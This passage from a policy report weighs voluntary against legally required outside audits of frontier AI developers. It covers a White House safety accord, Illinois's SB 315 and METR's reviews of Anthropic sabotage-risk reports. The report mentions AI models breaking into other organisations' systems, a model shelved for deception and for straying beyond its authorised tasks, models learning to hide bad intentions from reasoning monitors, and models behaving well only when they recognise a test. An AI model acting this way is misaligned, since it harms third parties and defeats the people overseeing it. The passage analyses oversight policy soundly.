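The signal fails if the careless developer can withhold a bad report, because the developer then risks only the fee. Its expected gain becomes 0.40 × 30 − 5, or $7 million, so it volunteers too. It also volunteers if it can restrict the auditor to topics where the chance of a bad report is only 10%, since volunteering is then worth $18 million. A voluntary audit is therefore a useful signal only when the company gives up some control over what the auditor examines and what the public reads.

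A mandate also creates information that a voluntary system would not, because the careless developer has to undergo an audit that it would have avoided. If the law requires publication, customers lose the clue they got from the company's choice but gain the report itself. A careful company could still stand out by doing more than the law requires, perhaps by buying an AAL-2 audit where the law would accept AAL-1. The signalling argument is thus a good reason to keep a legal minimum modest, but a poor reason to have no minimum at all. (Financial auditing offers some evidence on how much investors learn from the choice, since companies bought audits before laws required them.)

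The example also assumes that buyers will pay for proof of safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the people who worry about AI are not necessarily the ones buying it. A bank that buys an AI model will pay to protect its own data, but it has much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon.

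### The White House accord

The most ambitious attempt at voluntary auditing began on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

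The idea came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, identified the other person as House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives, Huang helped win their support, and administration officials reportedly contributed to the text.

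About six weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had objected to a more formal plan in a phone call with Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cited Business Insider. The proposed national regulator would have resembled FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to abandon the plan, but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) observed in early September that every binding review of AI proposed in Washington had become a voluntary one.

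The accord is under 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. The accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits." The companies gave no dates in September, but on December 3 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines below.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
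|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways" | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside examiner | Work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
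| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The hacking clause followed embarrassing disclosures. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

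The accord, which Trump called "morally binding," contains no penalties. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reported no stated mechanism for holding a company liable if it breaks its commitments. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted there, asked who would punish such a company. But he also thought such voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside," especially while calls for regulation were growing. Musk joked that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework," and Amodei described the accord as "a start."

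The accord requires more than the Forum's members say they already do, because each company must hire an outside examiner and put independent directors in charge of the results. The companies also gave themselves about three months from signing to hire auditors, whereas Illinois's audit duty starts about 18 months after the governor signed it into law. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

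However, the auditor checks only whether controls work "as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so poor controls can pass. Suppose a developer programs a monitor to check one in every thousand of its agents' actions. The developer would pass if the auditor confirmed that the monitor does this, even if a model could easily break into another company between checks. In the terms used for the state laws, this is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, and the company need not publish its standard. None of the four commitments obliges a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government.

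The timetable also raises doubts about how much the first round can achieve. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced that the companies would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. That is only a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and the minimum standards are due on the same day. The committees may well hold their first reviews before an auditor has found anything to report. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The commitments also let each company choose its own auditor, which raises a question about independence.

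### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Defenders of self-regulation gained a useful example the day before the accord, when news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC on September 29, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

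This is evidence of restraint. Holding back a finished model costs money and gives competitors time to catch up, and no regulator had ordered OpenAI to do it. According to the race argument for a mandate, a company in this position will be tempted to reinterpret the test results and release the model anyway, but OpenAI apparently resisted that temptation.

Outsiders could confirm that the model did not go on sale in October, but they could not tell from OpenAI's explanation how badly it had failed, how demanding the standard was, or whether commercial reasons also influenced the decision, since a disappointing model is easier to shelve than a brilliant one. They also could not tell whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model, which matters because the July break-ins involved models that were not yet on sale. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and an outsider would want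 to know whether the company had fixed the faults or merely found a model that passed the tests.

When OpenAI made the decision, California's SB 53 already required it to follow its published safety framework, and politicians were demanding stricter rules after the summer's incidents. It is hard to know whether the company would have acted the same way without the law or the political pressure. Withholding one model also provides little evidence about OpenAI's decisions on the models it released.

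An outside audit would have helped OpenAI here. An auditor who had seen the results could have confirmed that the model failed and that the company applied a standard it had written beforehand. Sceptics would then have had much less reason to suspect a publicity exercise.

### What a voluntary system leaves to the companies

The accord shows why critics worry about scope. A company can satisfy it by having a few controls examined, keep the report private and truthfully tell customers that it has an external auditor. Customers would probably assume that the auditor had examined more. A statute can prevent this by setting a minimum scope and requiring publication, although Illinois's law also lets the developer redact a great deal.

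Companies can also decline to take part. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch, according to Stan, but neither company signed. Both may have good outside testing of their own, but the accord gives nobody the right to check. A mandate like Illinois's applies to any developer above its thresholds. This difference matters most for the developer with the worst safeguards, because it has the most to hide from an auditor and auditing it would do the most good.

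Germany, Canada and at least 18 other governments signed a declaration on September 21 calling for compulsory tests and outside reviews of the most capable models, New Vision reported. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign.

Support for voluntary arrangements can also lapse. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. In June 2026 he signed a new order that set up a voluntary government review of certain models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government cannot approve or block a launch under the new scheme.

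Biden's order was compulsory, so this episode shows that a president can cancel any executive action with a signature, even a mandate. A statute is harder to undo because Congress or a state legislature would have to repeal it. The accord is more fragile than an executive order or a statute because a company or the White House can lose interest in it at any time. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development, which shows that even a company that cares about its reputation for safety may drop a commitment under competitive pressure.

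Defenders of voluntary audits can answer that a statute's permanence is also a weakness. If auditors learn next spring that they have been examining the wrong controls, the six companies could agree on better ones at their next meeting, while a legislature might take a year or more. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but legislators could still write a few lasting duties into law, such as having an audit, giving the auditor access and publishing the conclusion, and leave the test methods to a body that can revise them.

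### Why Anthropic and OpenAI backed a mandate

Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories of the accord, had already backed Illinois's compulsory audits. Even if voluntary audits are enough, a company that intends to pay for audits anyway has good reasons to want a law. A law would make its competitors bear the same cost and the same risk of an embarrassing report. It can also make an audit more believable, because the company no longer controls whether the audit happens or whether anyone may read the conclusion.

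Illinois's requirements were also acceptable to these companies because they write the frameworks that auditors check, they choose the auditors, and the fines are tiny compared with their revenue. Supporting a mild law may be a sensible way to avoid a harsher one, and a company that publicly favours audits can better influence what audits cover.

A less flattering explanation is that large companies gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. The $5 million audit in the earlier illustration would cost 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The shortage of qualified assessors could add to smaller companies' disadvantage if the largest developers sign long contracts with the best assessors, leaving newcomers to pay more or wait.

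The suspicion is reasonable, but it only partly fits the Illinois law. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, so the disadvantage falls mainly on medium-sized companies just above the threshold, not on the typical start-up. Legislators can reduce that disadvantage by making duties grow with company size, as the federal FRONTIER Act would. A rule is also not bad just because a company supports it for selfish reasons. The same suspicion applies to voluntary pledges. A company may sign one in the hope of avoiding a law, and Zuckerberg drafted the accord within weeks of objecting to a regulator.

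The signatories did not rule out a law, and their accord says that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps." Legislators could treat the first voluntary audits as a trial to learn how long an audit takes, how much it costs and which records companies are reluctant to show. But the accord does not require publication, so legislators would have to ask the companies for most of this information, and the companies could refuse unless a legislature subpoenaed it.

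## The objection that a mandate is premature

The trade groups that fought Illinois's SB 315 mostly argued that nobody yet knows how to do outside audits, not that such audits are useless. On their account, the law would require companies to buy a service that no one can yet provide. The complaint predates the Illinois bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements of California's first bill "premature" and asked the governor to veto it. If the objection is right, it counts equally against all three reasons for a mandate.

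### What the trade groups told Illinois

NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, made this objection most fully in its May testimony to a House committee, Bos (2026), *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but Bos said that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. The bill also had no procedure for certifying auditors and no plan for developing an auditing method. Bos wrote that developers would have to find "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or face penalties of up to $3 million.

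The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned Illinois's governor in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that such audits could become "process for process's sake." It wanted the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Virginia has told a state department to study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license and oversee independent verification organizations. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) asked Illinois to wait until other states had tried their own laws, saying that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on much the same grounds, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

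The groups had three further complaints. First, Bos objected to undefined terms, asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable" and whether "meaningful" human oversight means that a person reviews every decision or every tenth one. Second, when the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act circulated an earlier draft in June, a NetChoice official said its audits "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Third, Bos objected to differences between states, writing in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) that the bill went "materially further" than the laws of California and New York, and asking the governor to strike at least the audit clause.

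Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to hire the auditors, supported the bill. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, took their support as a sign that they could comply, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*. This is reasonable evidence, because a developer knows better than a trade association whether it can find someone to examine its records. It is weaker evidence about developers that have never worked with outside reviewers.

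### Which complaints apply to a compliance audit

In the letters, "standards" means two different things. Some are rules about how to audit, such as how much evidence to collect and when an auditor is too close to the client. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the profession has spent decades writing such rules for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in saying this. The other standards are rules about how safe a model must be. Hardly any of these exist, but an auditor doesn't need them to check whether a company kept its promises.

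| Complaint | In a compliance audit | In an adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed standard of safety | Minor, because the company's framework is the yardstick | Serious, because the assessor must decide how much risk is acceptable |
| No accredited auditors | True, but SB 315 asks for competence, not accreditation | True, and the necessary experts are scarcer |
| Undefined terms | The auditor must interpret vague promises and decide which deviations are "material" | The assessor must also interpret terms such as "unreasonable" risk |
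| Exposure of secrets | Mainly test records, minutes and security schedules | Often the model itself, with its safeguards switched off |

Bos's question about a 0.1% chance belongs in the right-hand column. It would have been a good objection to the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Illinois Act sets no maximum level of risk, so its auditors will not have to decide what percentage is acceptable.

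The trade groups have a better point about internal controls, which the auditor must also assess. The Act does not define good controls, so two auditors could easily reach different conclusions about the same company. But accounting firms already assess controls routinely, so this is the part of the job they are best prepared for.

The warning about penalties is exaggerated. The $3 million maximum applies only to repeat violations, and the attorney general would have to sue and win. A developer that hired the best auditor it could find would have a much stronger defence than one that hired none. Legislators could make that defence explicit by copying the European Code of Practice, which excuses a company that searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any.

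The complaint about conflicting state rules is a weak objection to audits for now, since neither California nor New York requires one. It would matter if two states required audits with different scopes, because a company might then have to pay two firms to read the same files. That would be a reason for states to accept each other's audits or for Congress to set a single rule.

The worry about secrets is legitimate for any audit. Each additional person who reads about an unrepaired security flaw could leak it. SB 315 lets developers keep auditors on site and restrict their notes, which reduces the risk of leaks but slows the work.

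### Four levels of assurance

Whether frontier AI is ready for auditing depends on how much confidence the audit has to provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which separate what auditors can already do from what would need new technology. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible |
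|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with its filters on or off, plus selected documents | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | The samples are representative and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
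| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model and process, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, given prompt investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, given prompt investment |

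An AAL-3 auditor should be able to say that a company has no undisclosed large training runs. To do this, the auditor must account for the company's chip use and match the total to its declared projects, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. The auditor also needs full access to the models without creating a new opportunity to steal them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure computing environments that protect both sides, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 also faces institutional obstacles, because someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit itself.

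AAL-4 is harder because the auditor has to assume that the company may be using all its resources to cheat. The paper takes this standard from the verification of arms-control treaties. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it computed, several independent audit teams, and destroying sample chips to check for tampering.

SB 315 does not mention these levels, but a useful audit under it would have to be close to AAL-2. According to the paper, an AAL-1 auditor cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and finding those gaps is the main purpose of a compliance audit. At AAL-2, the auditor can reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. Supporters of the law who call its audit modest are right that it avoids the hardest judgements about safety, but they understate the access it needs, which is more than most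 outside testers get today.

The paper also gives rough prices, which it warns are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at the higher levels several million dollars a year. The $5 million audit in this report's earlier illustration would therefore be unusually thorough. On the same assumptions, a $1 million audit would break even if the catastrophe it might prevent would cost about $830 million, instead of $4.2 billion. But a cheaper audit will miss more. If it caught only a third as many flaws, the break-even loss would be $2.5 billion. The lower price also makes Illinois's fines look less weak, since a $1 million penalty for refusing to hire an auditor would roughly equal the cost of hiring one.

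### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by the evaluator METR among the first AAL-1 audits. That summer Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR checked the argument over about ten weeks.

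According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read an unredacted version of the report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One assumption concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which Anthropic's monitors check for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may just learn to stop writing them down.

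Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider had found a mistake in the evidence for a safety claim by asking a follow-up question, which required no special technology or agreed national standard.

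The reviewers also objected that the model might pursue a bad goal without first reasoning about it in writing, and that it might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. They criticised Anthropic for not explaining how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low.

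The review also had weaknesses. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to check whether the accounts matched, but completed only one such interview before publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. Anthropic had the right to review the text before it was published, though METR says the company changed nothing.

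Illinois does not require anyone to check a developer's redactions, but METR has done this for a report by Anthropic. Its reviewers compared the public and private versions and stated publicly that the redactions were justified. They also persuaded Anthropic to add some information about a redacted passage that they considered important. A legislature could ask auditors to do the same, which would give the public some protection against excessive redaction without publishing the secrets.

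### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic has since repeated the exercise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took three weeks, during which METR asked more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two major objections. Anthropic had not done enough to find out whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, and it had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, mainly a small survey of its own staff. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

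METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but it didn't exist before release. Anthropic also held a general right to veto publication of this review. METR says it wants to limit such rights in future to removing sensitive information. Under SB 315, a company would have to publish at least a redacted version of an unfavourable report.

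In May, METR (2026) published a much less favourable review. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

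These reviews are strong evidence that outsiders can examine a frontier developer. METR judged whether Anthropic's argument for safety was good enough, rather than whether Anthropic had followed its own rules. That is closer to an adequacy assessment, and METR reached a critical verdict without an official standard. But one organisation did all three reviews, for a company that had invited it. Each time, METR examined an argument that Anthropic had already written, which is easier than building one from scratch. An auditor would have far less to work with at a developer that had never written a detailed case for the safety of its models.

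### What auditors cannot yet measure

Some of the trade groups' doubts have a technical basis. METR's worry that models can recognize tests is the most serious, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can mislead both honest developers and honest auditors. Models are hard to evaluate even without this problem. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, so an evaluator has to run each test repeatedly and start again when the model changes.

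The tests can also become too easy. In March 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55. A range that wide would not help an auditor decide whether a model had crossed a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

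Even a good review may soon be out of date because the developer has a newer model. When METR published its criticism in May, Anthropic already had Mythos Preview. METR states in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that neither Anthropic's report nor the review applies to that model. New models could make an annual audit outdated several times a year.

Most evaluators also lack access to a model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues found that they typically send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user would. They then cannot tell whether a harmless answer means that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that a filter hid it. The solution is mostly legal, because a law can give auditors access that a contract would not.

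These limits are less damaging to a compliance audit. A model may fool a test, but it can't easily change whether the company ran the test before the release date. The results also stay accurate for longer, since a finding that a company skipped two tests in 2028 will still be true in 2029. The technical limits are therefore a good argument against a law requiring auditors to certify models as safe, but a weak one against Illinois's law. They do limit how much safety anyone should expect from the Illinois audits, because a company can keep its promise to run a test that no longer works.

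### Whether auditors will be ready by 2028

Illinois legislators partly accepted the timing argument. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments moved the bill's deadline from 2027 to 2028, after recommendations from the state emergency agency, Anthropic and others. Companies and auditors therefore have about 18 months from the governor's signature until the audit requirement takes effect. The NYU Stern Center considers this enough time and expects the law to be a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise and standards.

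Some evidence suggests that auditors appear when customers want them. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, in September 2024 the American accreditation board ANAB first accredited a body to certify companies against the standard, and it accredited Sensiba in May 2025. A newer standard, AIUC-1, covers the security and reliability of AI agents. Schellman, which Desai runs, audits companies against it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined AIUC, the company behind the standard, to offer a combined examination. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the examination is being piloted and should launch fully in early 2027. Desai says it will include new tests every quarter.

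But these schemes mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI products. An auditor who can certify a customer-service agent may not know how to judge whether a developer's tests would detect that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The schemes are also not evidence that a mandate creates auditors, because ordinary commercial demand produced them and several began before Illinois acted. SB 315 will also deserve little credit for any new auditors that the voluntary White House accord attracts.

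No firm appears to be accredited specifically to audit a frontier developer's safety practices. The head of one industry group told The Center Square in May that no American company had such a credential, and Desai complained in November that the White House accord did not define who qualifies as an auditor. A supporter of the Illinois bill replied that specialist AI evaluation firms and large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work. Each has some of the necessary skills, since the specialists know how models fail and the accountants know how to examine controls and records. SB 315 allows these skills to be combined by accepting an auditor that hires or contracts with experts in frontier safety.

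The market also doesn't have to be large. If ten companies each needed a yearly audit that occupied eight people for four months, the work would require about 27 full-time auditors. The real figure could be two or three times higher, but the profession would still be small. However, the people with the right knowledge are the ones AI developers most want to hire, and some already do paid work for the companies they would have to audit.

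Standards have moved more slowly. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes issued its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers the steps of an evaluation in order, starting with choosing what to test, and builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AISI reports that when the network's members met in Seoul that month, they were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. The guidance should make tests more consistent, but an auditor also needs to know how many records to sample and how serious a lapse must be before a company has failed to "substantially" comply. NIST's *Outline* of a possible standard for AI testing and verification is at an earlier stage, and NIST has asked readers whether whole sections are missing.

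Auditors will probably be able to do basic compliance audits by 2028, though the first reports are likely to use different methods and be hard to compare. Those differences support part of CCIA's prediction, but they don't show that Illinois should have studied the matter before requiring audits. A study done before a mandate could count only existing auditors, and few firms will train staff for an audit that nobody has to buy. Illinois could also run CCIA's study during the 18 months before the duty begins and use it to decide what to include in the auditors' standards.

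Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the duty begins only once the government has licensed a verification organisation, so no company could be penalised for going unaudited when there was nobody to hire. But if officials were slow to issue licences, the duty might never begin, which would give opponents of the audits a reason to delay licensing. Illinois's fixed date avoids that risk, but some audits in the first year or two would be poor.

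## The objection that audits give false assurance

An auditor with all the skills Illinois requires can still have a reason to go easy on a client. Under SB 315 the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which Brundage and colleagues call the "auditee pays" model. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

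Critics conclude that a mandate would mostly produce lenient reports. They also think these reports would do harm, because officials and customers who see a clean report have less reason to investigate further. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains the conflict of interest most fully. Weil, a law professor, wants more outside scrutiny of AI developers and objects mainly to letting them hire the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the FRONTIER Act would license.

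### How a client can buy leniency

An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the auditor charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years. A harsh report in the first year puts the other $9 million at risk. A mild report hurts the auditor only if a disaster follows and investigators trace it to something the auditor should have caught, and in most years there is no disaster.

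Credit ratings provide some evidence of this effect, because companies often pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

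A developer can also get a lenient report even if every auditor is honest. SB 315 requires the auditor to decide which lapses are "material," and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a developer asks three firms whether a particular lapse is material, and each independently has a 50% chance of calling it immaterial. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the developer can then hire that firm.

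The small number of AI developers makes this worse. An auditor with three clients loses a third of its income when one leaves. Many existing assessors are small enough to be vulnerable to this dependence, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. A large accounting firm could more easily survive losing an audit fee, but it might also hope to sell tax advice or consulting to the same developer.

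Even an assessor that charges nothing may feel pressure to soften its criticism because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it needs developers' cooperation to get access to future models. The problem is probably worse for voluntary audits, since the developer can end the whole arrangement. The White House accord also lets companies choose their examiners and, as Desai complains, does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection therefore supports changing how auditors are hired and paid, but it is a poor argument for preferring voluntary audits.

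### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in separate partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the scandal destroyed Andersen too. The firm had far more to lose than one client's fees, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended heavily on Enron.

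The auditor EY gave clean opinions on Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to sign the latest accounts because it could find no evidence that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian banks, existed. Confirming balances directly with the bank is among the most basic steps in an audit, but for several years EY had reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking with a bank in Singapore. After the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting in 2019, the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. The regulator had other reasons for trusting Wirecard, but years of clean opinions made the sceptics easier to dismiss.

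Supporters of AI audits point out that Boeing cannot decide alone whether an aircraft is safe, but it came close to doing so with the 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and officials did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The employees approving the designs were on Boeing's payroll, so the case is more extreme than an outside audit, but it shows that a government's approval can hide how much of the checking the company did itself.

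Three notorious cases can't show how often auditors are lenient, since audits that go well attract little attention. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* offers Walmart as a counterexample, arguing that investors mostly trust the retailer's accounts because private auditors check them under public oversight. To find out how often auditors understate problems, someone has to repeat their work.

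### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

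In practice, hardly anyone trusted the results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about $480, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

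- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

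Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
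| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with repeat readings, across all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at their other plants. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest firms.

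The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over.

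Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have shopped for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the auditors.

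### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

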